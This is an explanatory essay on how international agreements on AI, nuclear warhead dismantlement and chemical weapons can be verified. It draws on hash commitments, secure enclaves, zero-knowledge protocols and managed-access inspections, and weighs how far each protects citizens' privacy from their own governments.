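# Verifying international agreements without building domestic surveillance

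## What verification reveals, and to whom

Verification means checking, without relying on trust, that a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. States do this with satellites that photograph missile fields, seismometers that detect underground explosions, and inspectors who walk through factories. Most of the practice developed around weapons, but banks and health ministries now also run checks under international rules. Since about 2023, researchers have been drafting schemes for agreements on artificial intelligence. In these schemes, the "prover" makes a claim and must show that it is true, and the "verifier" checks it.

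Domestic surveillance is a state's systematic collection of information about people on its own territory. Verification has a different target but can use the same instruments. A camera installed at a factory gate to count lorries for a treaty also films the workers walking in.

### Why a check gives something away

Many agreements between rivals fall apart unless each side can see what the other is doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists three purposes of verification: catching breaches, deterring them, and giving compliant states an official way to show that they comply. The reasoning comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat, yet each gains by cheating while the other cooperates. Cooperation can last if the game continues and each player detects cheating soon enough to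 respond. States have managed without inspectors when they could observe each other on their own. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century, for example, had no cooperative checks because governments thought it infeasible to build up a fleet in secret.

A ban on underground nuclear tests was harder to verify because seismometers could not always tell a test from an earthquake. Checking required on-site inspections, which could also reveal things unrelated to testing. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to police a complete test ban, but Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, not technical ones. The negotiators never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

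In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman turned this difficulty into a general theory. Monitoring has to make a state's arming transparent enough to assure its rival, but not so transparent that it threatens the state's own security, and often no arrangement does both. The difficulty depends largely on what is being monitored. A missile silo is large, fixed and visible from orbit. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and inspectors who visit to find out which will also see the rest of the plant.

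### Three exposures

Coe and Vaynman are concerned with a state's secrets reaching a foreign rival. Agreements on AI would also put at risk corporate intellectual property and the privacy of people whose data is in AI datasets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, uses "confidentiality" for the protection of all three, which obscures the fact that a different party would learn the information in each case.

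Verification can reveal state secrets to a foreign rival, as when an inspector counting AI chips works out how fast a country could mobilise its computing power. The same visit can reveal company secrets to competitors by showing how a laboratory organises its training. People's data can reach their own government even without a foreign inspector, if an agreement requires somebody inside the country to keep a record about them.

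Governments negotiate treaties and companies lobby governments, so both can push to protect their own secrets. Often nobody in the negotiations defends personal data, because the government negotiating the treaty may be the one people need protection from. A verification system can therefore protect state and company secrets thoroughly and do nothing to protect personal data.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits at the boundary of an AI data centre and computes short digital fingerprints of everything that passes in or out. The verifier receives only the fingerprints, and the operator can confirm that nothing else leaks out with them. The operator must store the full traffic for as long as the agreement requires. In the setting the paper considers, that traffic is customers' requests to a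 language model and the model's answers. A foreign verifier reads none of it, but the readable archive stays in the country, within reach of whatever powers the local police and security services have. The design requirements did not include protecting users from the host state, meaning the state on whose territory a system operates.

Harack and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that corporations and individuals face their own tradeoffs, but they mostly don't discuss them. They suggest that mechanisms good enough to reassure armies and intelligence agencies could, in most cases, also protect commercial and personal information. That is probably right for protection against outsiders, but the reasoning doesn't extend to protection against the host state, because citizens sometimes need to keep information from their own government and armies rarely do.

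### Function creep and structured transparency

Function creep is the use of a system for purposes other than the one it was approved for. It can happen to a record, when someone analyzes existing data for a new purpose, or to an instrument, when its owner changes what it detects. Smart electricity meter readings are an example of the first. They can help households waste less power, but without any change to the meter, the same readings can also show when a family is at home and even which television channel it is watching.

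*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the trouble to what it calls the copy problem: whoever receives information can usually use it without further technical limits, though the law may punish misuse afterwards. The paper calls the opposite condition structured transparency. A system has it to the extent that it enforces standards that its designers set in advance about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. Old examples include the secret ballot and the bomb-sniffing dog, which can clear a bag without revealing its contents.

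Trask and colleagues split the idea into five parts and illustrate them with a mailed letter. The envelope provides input privacy, because the postal service can carry the message without reading it. Output privacy means that the writer leaves out anything she does not want the reader to deduce. The signature provides input verification by showing where the letter came from, and a wax seal provides output verification by showing that nobody tampered with it on the way. They illustrate flow governance, which concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement, with a safe that only the recipient can open.

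Flow governance matters most for function creep. A handler can retrain an explosives dog to smell banknotes, and the traveller with the suitcase will see no difference. The envelope, signature and seal may all still work while somebody changes the purpose of the whole system. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are "morally agnostic" and that one must ask for whom any ideal flow of information is ideal.

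### Four questions to ask of any system

Some checks reveal facts about objects, such as the number of warheads, while others reveal facts about people, such as who a cloud company's customers are. The same kind of check can do either depending on scale, since an electricity reading describes machinery at a data centre and a family's habits at a house. The usual ratings of intrusiveness do not separate the two. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for example, grades ways of locating exported chips on a single scale, rating site visits "invasive" and audits of the computing capacity that cloud providers supply to customers "relatively invasive". A government guarding its sites would probably agree that visits are more intrusive, but a cloud customer might reverse the order, because a visitor who counts racks learns nothing about her.

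Verification nearly always produces a more detailed record than the verdict, such as a photograph, a spectrum or a log, so it matters who holds that record. Even when the verdict is one word, the log may be kept for years. Daley warns states to consider what an adversary could infer from stored data with future analytical systems, and the warning applies equally to a ministry that holds data on its own citizens.

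Control over what the system looks for is easy to overlook because it is usually exercised through software. Baker and colleagues describe secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. The chip's maker normally approves the software, but a verifier could take over that role, and whoever holds it decides what the chip reports. Baker and colleagues also note that the infrastructure for running compliance tests could work for any rule. This is good engineering, but it also means that machinery built to search for prohibited biological data could search for something else if given a new list.

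A state could notice and object to such a change more easily than a person whose messages pass through the system. Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, under which the inspected party should be able to check for itself what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. In a treaty, the inspected party is a state, which has lawyers and engineers and can walk out. A person has no such standing unless domestic law provides it. Harack (2026), the lead author of the Oxford report, observes in the essay *AI Verification* that a verifier may also have to hide the content of its tests, because a prover who knew them could prepare its systems to pass. If the tests are hidden, outsiders cannot see whether they have changed.

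### Three tools

Modern proposals lean on three techniques from cryptography and computer engineering.

A hash commitment fixes a record now without revealing it. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny edit changes the string completely. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Suppose a laboratory writes down how many chips it has today, adds a long random number, hashes the two together and gives the inspector the result. A year later the inspector asks for the original count and random number, hashes them and compares the strings. If they match, the laboratory has not altered its record. Without the random number, the inspector could hash every plausible chip count until one matched. The method cannot show that the count was true, and it works only if somebody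 keeps the original.

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that can prove which program it is running and hides its data from the machine's owner. For example, a government institute may want to test an AI company's model when the company will not hand over the model and the institute will not hand over its test questions, which may contain dangerous knowledge about weapons. Both sides first read the test program, then each sends its material encrypted so that only that program can unlock it. The hardware runs the program and signs the result, and the parties see only a score. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange of this kind. Harack thinks existing hardware is secure enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its makers did not design it to withstand attacks by great powers. He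 adds that a service could use such hardware to prove to customers that it cannot retain their data.

The third tool, a zero-knowledge proof, convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a prover might have two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to a colour-blind verifier. The prover wants to show that the colours differ without disclosing which ball is red.

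The verifier hides both balls behind his back and brings one out. He hides it again, brings out either the same ball or the other one at random, and asks whether he switched. If the colours differ, the prover can see the answer and is right every time. If they are the same, she can only guess, so she passes *n* rounds with probability (1/2)ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds. The verifier ends up practically certain that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is which. His choices must be unpredictable, because a prover who knew the sequence could cheat. A film of the session wouldn't persuade anyone else, since the two of them could have agreed on the answers beforehand. An inspector can therefore be convinced by such a proof without gaining any secret or evidence to pass on. Physicists have adapted the idea to checking nuclear warheads.

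All of these tools limit what the verifier learns, but not what it may ask. A government could require every citizen to provide a zero-knowledge proof that their messages contain no banned phrase. It would learn only whether each person passed, but it would still have built a system of censorship. A pass-or-fail result protects a state's secrets almost perfectly, but for an individual, a fail may be enough to bring a visit from the police.

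### What a check on AI would look at

Most proposals start with the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI systems because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical and countable. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) identifies two violations worth detecting: unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs (the long computations that produce a new model). The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) suggests a longer list that includes the number and location of chips, the training data, and whether a system is used in a particular industry such as finance or healthcare. An agreement might also limit chips to running certain models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks that declared chips only run existing models and do no large-scale training.

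Verifying what chips are doing raises many more questions about ordinary people than counting the chips does, because it means proving a negative. An operator can best show that it is not secretly training a forbidden model by accounting for everything its chips did, and much of that was answering people's questions. Inspecting warheads does not involve civilians' correspondence in this way. Baker and colleagues count users' prompts and the model's replies among the "data" that an agreement could cover. Their scheme would have operators declare this usage data through technology that keeps it confidential from the verifier. A duty to keep such records for later checking is in tension with Harack's promise to customers of services that can prove they retain nothing.

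Baker and colleagues confine their scheme to activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, which they note limits the potential for government overreach. The threshold exempts small firms and home computers, but not the customers of a large AI service, whose requests run on the machines that the agreement covers. It would also be hard to enforce. Harack and colleagues observe that a developer could split one big training run into a thousand small jobs, so any small job in a data centre might be part of a forbidden run. They propose testing a random sample of the small jobs, which would be enough to catch a major evasion but would still open some innocent customers' work to examination, if only by a machine.

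*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Hardware measures are the most common, with seven proposals including on-site inspectors and seven including a registry of where chips are. But some measures concern people directly. Two proposals would require providers of computing power to check their customers' identities, two would license developers or users, and two would monitor where AI researchers work.

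## Checking nuclear warheads without seeing inside them

Suppose two nuclear powers agree to dismantle a thousand warheads each. An inspector watching a sealed container enter a workshop needs to be sure that it holds a real warhead, because the host could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon. The shape of the warhead's parts and their mix of isotopes (forms of one element whose atoms differ in mass) would show whether it is real, but these are the details the host most wants to hide. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that such details could help others build or improve a bomb and let a rival model the host's weapons. Disclosing them would arguably also break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear-armed members promise not to help other states get the bomb.

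Washington and Moscow long avoided the difficulty of checking warheads by counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are easier to see. New START, their last such treaty, expired in February 2026. It counted deployed long-range warheads but not stored or retired warheads or short-range weapons. A treaty covering those would need a way to check the warheads themselves.

### A machine that shows only pass or fail

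In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants around the world, began the Trilateral Initiative. They wanted the agency to be able to check plutonium and uranium from weapons programmes, including intact warhead components. In *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, Shea (2001), who headed the project's office at the agency, describes how the partners considered every measurement method they could think of, starting with the agency's standard ones. Each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

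They settled on an information barrier, meaning equipment that measures a secret object but shows the inspector only an agreed result. The host places the container in a closed chamber with two kinds of detector. A gamma-ray spectrometer measures the energies of the radiation, which differ for each isotope, to determine whether plutonium is present and in what isotopic mix. A neutron counter records how often neutrons arrive in bunches, which gives the plutonium's mass.

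A computer inside the chamber then checks the readings against criteria that both sides know. The object must contain plutonium, with at most one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, and its mass must exceed an agreed minimum. The inspector sees only whether the object passed. A security circuit disables the system if anyone opens an access panel. The inspector can also test the machine with reference samples, some that should pass and some that should fail.

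The host must be sure that such a machine leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it. Specialists call the first check certification and the second authentication. Under the Trilateral plan, the country that owned the plutonium would build the machine and its own security officials would certify it. The IAEA's normal ways of authenticating equipment did not work under those limits, and Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task. The partners leaned towards having the country build several copies, so that the agency could take one away to examine and put the others under seal.

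The agency never used the system to inspect weapons material under an agreement. The United States wanted to submit whole warhead cores for inspection, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. After elections in both countries, the new administrations chose, in Shea's later account, to "call it a success, and walk away". The project ended in 2002, but Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that its draft agreement could still be used.

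Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007, the first in which a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them worked together on the problem. Each country built a prototype of a jointly designed instrument, in which a gamma-ray detector fed an electronic unit (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010). The unit showed a green light if the container held the declared material and a red light if not, then deleted its data. The teams tried both prototypes in June 2009 on a mock bomb with a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium. Norway played the nuclear power, "Torland", and Britain sent the inspectors. In 2012 they tested a version for plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, on samples of hundreds of grams. This version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeded a threshold.

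The designers tried to make the machine easy to inspect. They built it from standard commercial parts in modules, and the inspector could ask the host to swap any module before a test and examine the one removed. After the test, the inspector could examine every module except the one that had processed the data, which is also where a hidden trick would most likely be. The team wrote the software twice, once in the high-level language Ada and once in assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions, to learn which would be easier to authenticate. In *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the two governments still described the machine as a research tool.

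Even a trustworthy detector can give misleading results if someone tampers with its surroundings. In December 2010, Norwegian inspectors visited a mock warhead store at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts would not discuss how the containers were built or provide plans of the building, so the inspectors could not judge whether somebody might fool the detector, and they left without a measurement strategy.

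Modern chips make authentication harder still. Kowitt and colleagues note that an integrated circuit may hold millions of components around 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so neither side can show that a chip has no undeclared circuitry. A host might hide a circuit that turns the light green on a secret signal, and a chip from the inspector's side might store the spectrum for later. Some researchers have proposed "vintage verification", which uses computers from the 1980s because their parts are larger, but both sides would still have to trust the software. Because of the same difficulty, Cankaya and colleagues designed their fingerprinting device for AI data centres to work without needing processors that both sides trust.

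### A measurement that never records the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes an inspection in which the secret data never exists in readable form, so no machine has to guard it. The inspector compares the inspected object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, known as a template or "golden copy", and learns whether the two match. The Trilateral machine instead checked a few attributes, so a host who knew the thresholds would know which fakes would pass, such as a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass.

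An earlier version, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), explains the principle with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She pours an equal, secret number of marbles into each of two buckets, then empties one bag into each bucket. If Bob counts the same total in both buckets, the bags held equal numbers, but he cannot work out what that number was. To guard against rigged buckets, Alice prepares ten pairs, and Bob picks nine to check before she uses the tenth.

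In the warhead version, a beam of fast neutrons passes through the object to a bank of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern of counts would normally form an image of the inside. The detectors are glass tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron can make a droplet burst into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so each tube adds up the neutrons from several exposures without electronics.

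For example, the two sides might agree that the tube behind one point of the warhead should end with 1,000 bubbles, the number it would show with nothing between it and the beam. A true warhead lets through enough neutrons at that point to make 300 bubbles, a number only the host knows. Before the inspection, the host privately exposes the tube until it holds about 700 bubbles, then covers it. During the inspection, a true warhead adds about 300, so the inspector counts about 1,000, the number she already knew.

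A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 400 bubbles would bring the total to about 1,100, compared with the 1,000 expected from a true warhead. Neutron counts vary by chance, following a Poisson distribution, so their standard deviation is the square root of the expected count. For 1,000 bubbles that is about 32, which puts the fake about three standard deviations out. A true warhead would deviate that far roughly once in 600 tries. Ten repetitions make the evidence much stronger, because the expected totals become 10,000 and 11,000 while the standard deviation grows only to 100.

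The preload has to be random as well. If the host put exactly 700 bubbles in the tube every time, all the scatter in the total would come from the warhead's 300 bubbles, and it would be about 17 instead of 32. An inspector who saw many results could square the scatter and recover the secret 300. If the preload instead varies with a Poisson distribution around 700, its variance of 700 plus the warhead's 300 makes 1,000, the same as for an empty beam. A warhead that passed 600, with a preload of 400, would give the same spread of totals. The inspector could have generated such numbers on her own, so she learns nothing from them. Giving each tube its own exposure to a neutron source supplies the right randomness, because the neutrons arrive at random.

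A dishonest host might prepare a matching preload of 600 for the fake. To counter this, the inspector randomly chooses at the last moment which set of preloaded tubes goes with which object. With one reference warhead and one fake, there is an even chance that the sets are swapped, and the reference warhead then gives about 900 and the fake about 1,100. A cheating host has a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected for five rounds, and Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at that point at 95%. The wrong totals would also reveal something about the objects in the beam. In Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, an outside expert said that this leak discourages attempts to cheat.

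All of this shows only that the objects are alike. A host could present ten identical dummies, and they would all match. The inspector therefore needs other evidence that at least one object is genuine. The usual proposal is to let the inspector pick a missile at random from those on active duty and take its warhead, because a state that put dummies on those missiles would be disarming itself. The parties must then keep that warhead under continuous watch between inspections, which reviewers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons lab, considered a significant extra constraint (2015). They did think that choosing the preloads and equipment at the last minute could be valuable in a verification regime.

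### Tests with cubes, foils and uranium plates

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the protocol at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes as the reference "warhead" and hid each test object under an aluminium hood, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. They ran each comparison ten times, at about 120 bubbles per detector per run, and added the counts to reach a target of 1,191 per detector. They then measured how far the seven totals departed from that target, using a statistic that should be about 7 if the objects match.

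| Object under the hood | Departure from target | Chance that a matching object departs this far |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed, left to right | 453 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | about 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced by aluminium | 18 | 1.3% |

The last row shows the method near its limit. If inspectors rejected everything as unusual as that object, they would also reject about one genuine warhead in 75, so the team recommended a tighter criterion or more repetitions. The experiment used one beam energy and one viewing angle, and no nuclear material. Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection with ten objects, one of them the reference. If a mismatched fake has a 10% chance of passing a single test, a host who fakes the other nine and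 prepares preloads to suit them escapes detection 19% of the time. There is a one in ten chance that the preloads are assigned as he planned, and otherwise he has a 10% chance of passing. More rounds would reduce the figure.

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed using a metal foil to keep a warhead's composition secret during inspection. In the scheme, described in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), high-energy X-rays pass through the object. The nuclei of each isotope absorb photons at a few exact energies, so an object rich in plutonium-239 removes photons at that isotope's energies. The remaining beam strikes a foil that contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. Nuclei in the foil absorb photons at those energies and re-emit them, a process called nuclear resonance fluorescence,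 and a detector counts them. More plutonium in the object leaves fewer photons for the foil to re-emit, but the count also depends on the foil, so the inspector cannot work out what the warhead contains. She can still compare the reference and the candidate, because both are measured with the same foil. Vavrek and colleagues (2017) tested the scheme on stand-ins for genuine and hoax warheads in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. Signals at photon energies near 2.2 million electronvolts distinguished them with high confidence in realistic measuring times.

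The MIT detector has a single pixel, so each measurement gives one number, not a picture. Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026), in *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, studied what an inspector could recover from many such numbers. In simulation, they reconstructed spheres with up to three layers from 1,030 readings with 1% noise. They assumed the objects were perfectly round with a known centre, and they left out the foil, so they did not break the full scheme. But many readings together may reveal the shape, so a treaty would have to limit how many readings inspectors can take.

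Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, replaced the X-rays with neutrons, and Kowitt and colleagues have now removed the chips from the measuring circuit. Their neutrons travel two metres to a detector, so the slower ones arrive later. Uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons of 8.8 electronvolts, which arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 microseconds and, for comparison, those that arrive between 95 and 105 microseconds, which the uranium does not strongly absorb. It blocks all other signals before anything can record them and shows each count on a row of small lights.

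The team placed a foil of highly enriched uranium, representing a genuine warhead, in the beam behind a second uranium foil that represented the host's secret mask. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 ± 0.008. A plate of depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235, gave 0.482 ± 0.016, a difference of six standard deviations. However, these were flat sheets at opposite ends of the enrichment scale, and the team has not yet tested the circuit on a fake with the right isotopes in the wrong shape. The neutron source was also unstable. Count rates varied by more than 15% on one day, and the result comes from the two steady days.

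The circuit consists of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough for either side to X-ray or cut open. Only 15 of them carry the raw signal. The inspectors could also supply several identical sets, and the host could destroy and examine all but two. If the inspectors had doctored two sets out of ten, the chance that both survived would be 1 in 45. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still tamper with simple parts, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply or the neutron source.

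A match would also not show that the host had declared all its warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype for that related task. A state makes hash commitments to its records of where its warheads are, then uses digital zero-knowledge proofs to show that the records comply with a treaty. The proofs cover only the records, so someone would still have to check the records against actual warheads.

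No treaty has used any of these methods. A 1993 agreement let the United States monitor Russia as it diluted uranium from weapons into reactor fuel, but only after Russia had taken the warheads apart. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another. Research continues in several countries, including China, where a team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy published its own zero-knowledge scheme in 2025.

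### Why the instruments are hard to turn on people

These instruments measure how radiation leaves an object or passes through it, and they keep little data. The British and Norwegian machine deletes its data, the bubble tubes hold the expected totals, and the MIT circuit retains a few counts. The only sensitive record is the set of radiographs the host makes to prepare the preloads, which stays with the host, the state that designed the warhead.

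A software barrier would make it easiest to change what the instruments look for, because a new program might go unnoticed. In the circuit that Kowitt and colleagues built, someone would have to adjust the timing controls by hand, and the negotiators would already have fixed the settings. Engineers from both sides would be in the room, and either government could stop the inspection.

The procedures around the instrument do involve monitoring people. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors placed cameras in the dismantlement area and swept it with radiation monitors. The hosts checked the inspectors' identity documents and CVs, searched them with a metal detector and reviewed their notes. These measures cover guards, technicians and visitors at a military site, not the general population.

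This method is safe for citizens mostly because of what it inspects. Warheads hold no personal information, there are only thousands of them, and a device that compares neutron shadows would be no use to the police for learning about a citizen. The cryptography is there to hide the host's warhead design from the inspector. To see how much it would protect people, one can consider applying the same method to something personal. Philippe and colleagues suggest using physical zero-knowledge proofs in forensic DNA analysis, and the 2014 paper proposed comparing personal data without measuring it first.

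If police compared a suspect's DNA with a crime scene sample in this way, they would learn whether the two matched without holding a genetic profile that they could later search for relatives or diseases. That would improve on an ordinary DNA database, because much function creep begins with the leftover record. But if police had the power to compel samples, they could still run the comparison on a whole town, and the residents, unlike the warhead's owner, would have no say over the preloads or the number of readings.

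## Inspecting chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans chemical arms, sends international inspectors into privately owned factories because some ingredients of nerve and mustard agents also go into pesticides, inks and plastics. Unlike nuclear warheads, most chemical plants belong to companies rather than governments, and a company has rights against its own government. In the United States these include a constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, so the treaty had to fit domestic privacy law before anyone could enforce it there.

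### Declarations and routine inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections on behalf of 193 member states. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, sets out the three lists of chemicals, or schedules, on which the inspections are based. Schedule 1 covers poisons with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some legitimate uses but that industry does not make in large amounts. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics.

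Every year each government declares the plants that work with these chemicals, along with other plants that could make them. In Britain the energy department, DESNZ, does this under a 1996 act. Inspectors then visit some of the declared sites to check whether the declarations are accurate. By the end of August 2025 they had made 4,891 visits in more than 80 countries.

The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 industry inspections in 39 countries during 2025. Eleven were at Schedule 1 sites, 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 10 at Schedule 3 sites and 130 at other plants. Inspectors rarely take samples. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) mentions six sampling missions that year.

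The organisation planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but it may lack the money to carry them out. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that a quarter of its €83 million annual budget was missing in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its full share. The new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would pause in December.

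Routine inspections can catch a false statement about a declared plant, but they do not cover plants that the government has not declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. The OPCW could never confirm that Syria's declaration was complete, and it later found that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks. Since the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors have confirmed that it deliberately hid parts of its programme.

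### Challenge inspections

The treaty provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop it.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms this for the period since 1997 and also shows that many governments have not made the arrangements a quick inspection would need. Fifty-one had not named the airports or other entry points inspectors should use, and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies for inspectors.

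States have suspected other members of violating the Convention. According to *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, the United States, Israel and several Western allies believe that Iran, a member, has long had an illicit programme. An accuser may hesitate to request an inspection because it might have to reveal its intelligence, it could face a retaliatory request, and a search that found nothing would help the accused. States have preferred milder procedures. Ukraine asked the OPCW for technical help in identifying chemicals found on the battlefield, and three African governments put formal questions to Sudan through the Executive Council.

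### Managed access, step by step

The rules for challenge inspections are the treaty's fullest attempt to let inspectors look for one thing without seeing everything else. They form Part X of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. Their central idea is managed access, which lets the host cover or restrict access to anything irrelevant, provided it shows compliance in another way.

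The accusing state names the site and explains its concern. The host state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No citizen of either state may join the inspection team, though the accusing state may send an observer, who sees only as much of the site as the host allows.

The two sides then settle the perimeter. The accuser's proposed line must run at least ten metres outside any building or security fence. The host may propose a different line, but that line must enclose the whole area the accuser requested. Negotiations can continue for 72 hours after the team reaches the site, and if they fail, the host's line becomes final. The host can delay access this way, but it must still admit the inspectors to the requested area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

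A host could use four and a half days to remove evidence, so the Annex requires monitoring of the exits. The host must start recording departing vehicles no later than 12 hours after the inspectors land. Once at the site, the inspectors keep traffic logs, photograph and film the exits, and may inspect departing vehicles, subject to managed access. They may not inspect people, anything that enters, or private cars that leave. Workers are therefore filmed but not searched, so someone could still carry out something small.

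Without such monitoring, items can be moved before inspectors arrive, as reportedly happened in Syria. In August 2025 the OPCW heard of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, but security conditions delayed a visit until late January 2026. Syrian officials then reported that the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had apparently ended up in a scrapyard. Inspectors found what may have been pieces of them there.

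Inside the perimeter, the host may remove sensitive papers, log off computers and cover equipment. It may also limit the analysis of samples to checking whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present. This limit acts as an information barrier by keeping inspectors from learning the recipe for the factory's product.

The host may also ask for random selective access, which limits inspectors to an agreed number of buildings but lets them choose which ones. Suppose a site has 20 buildings, three of them hide weapons work, and the parties agree that inspectors may enter five. The inspectors then have about a 60% chance of entering at least one of the three. If only one building hides the work, the chance falls to 25%. The host cannot know in advance which buildings the inspectors will choose, just as Alice could not know which of her buckets Bob would check.

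If the host withholds access to something, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the hidden item has nothing to do with the accusation. For example, it might partly uncover a shrouded item or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host decides how much to reveal, so a cheat could offer unconvincing proof, but the inspection team's report must assess how much access and cooperation the team received. The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the host agrees to extend it.

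### What happens to the information

Under the Annex, inspectors must not seek or record anything clearly unrelated to the accusation, or keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. Before the final report circulates, the host sees a draft and may ask the OPCW to withhold confidential details that do not concern chemical weapons. The inspectors' detailed findings on the accusation stay with the OPCW's staff in The Hague.

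The treaty's Confidentiality Annex has the same legal force as its articles, as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains. The OPCW sorts sensitive information into three classes, "restricted", "protected" and "highly protected", and gives staff access according to what their work requires. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the policy as a balance between disclosing enough to demonstrate compliance and protecting the information states provide. The commission settles disputes between the organisation and its members over breaches of confidentiality.

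These secrecy rules mainly serve governments. A state can consent to the release of information about itself, but the treaty does not give the same power to the factory owner or anyone named in the factory's records. The rules also cannot prevent theft. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the OPCW blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails and one advanced malware campaign of a kind that aims to access its information.

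### Warrants for treaty inspections

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant when an owner refused them entry. International inspectors would face the same objection. The convention allows for this by requiring the host country to provide "the greatest degree of access" while taking account of its constitutional obligations on property and searches. The host may not use those obligations to conceal a violation.

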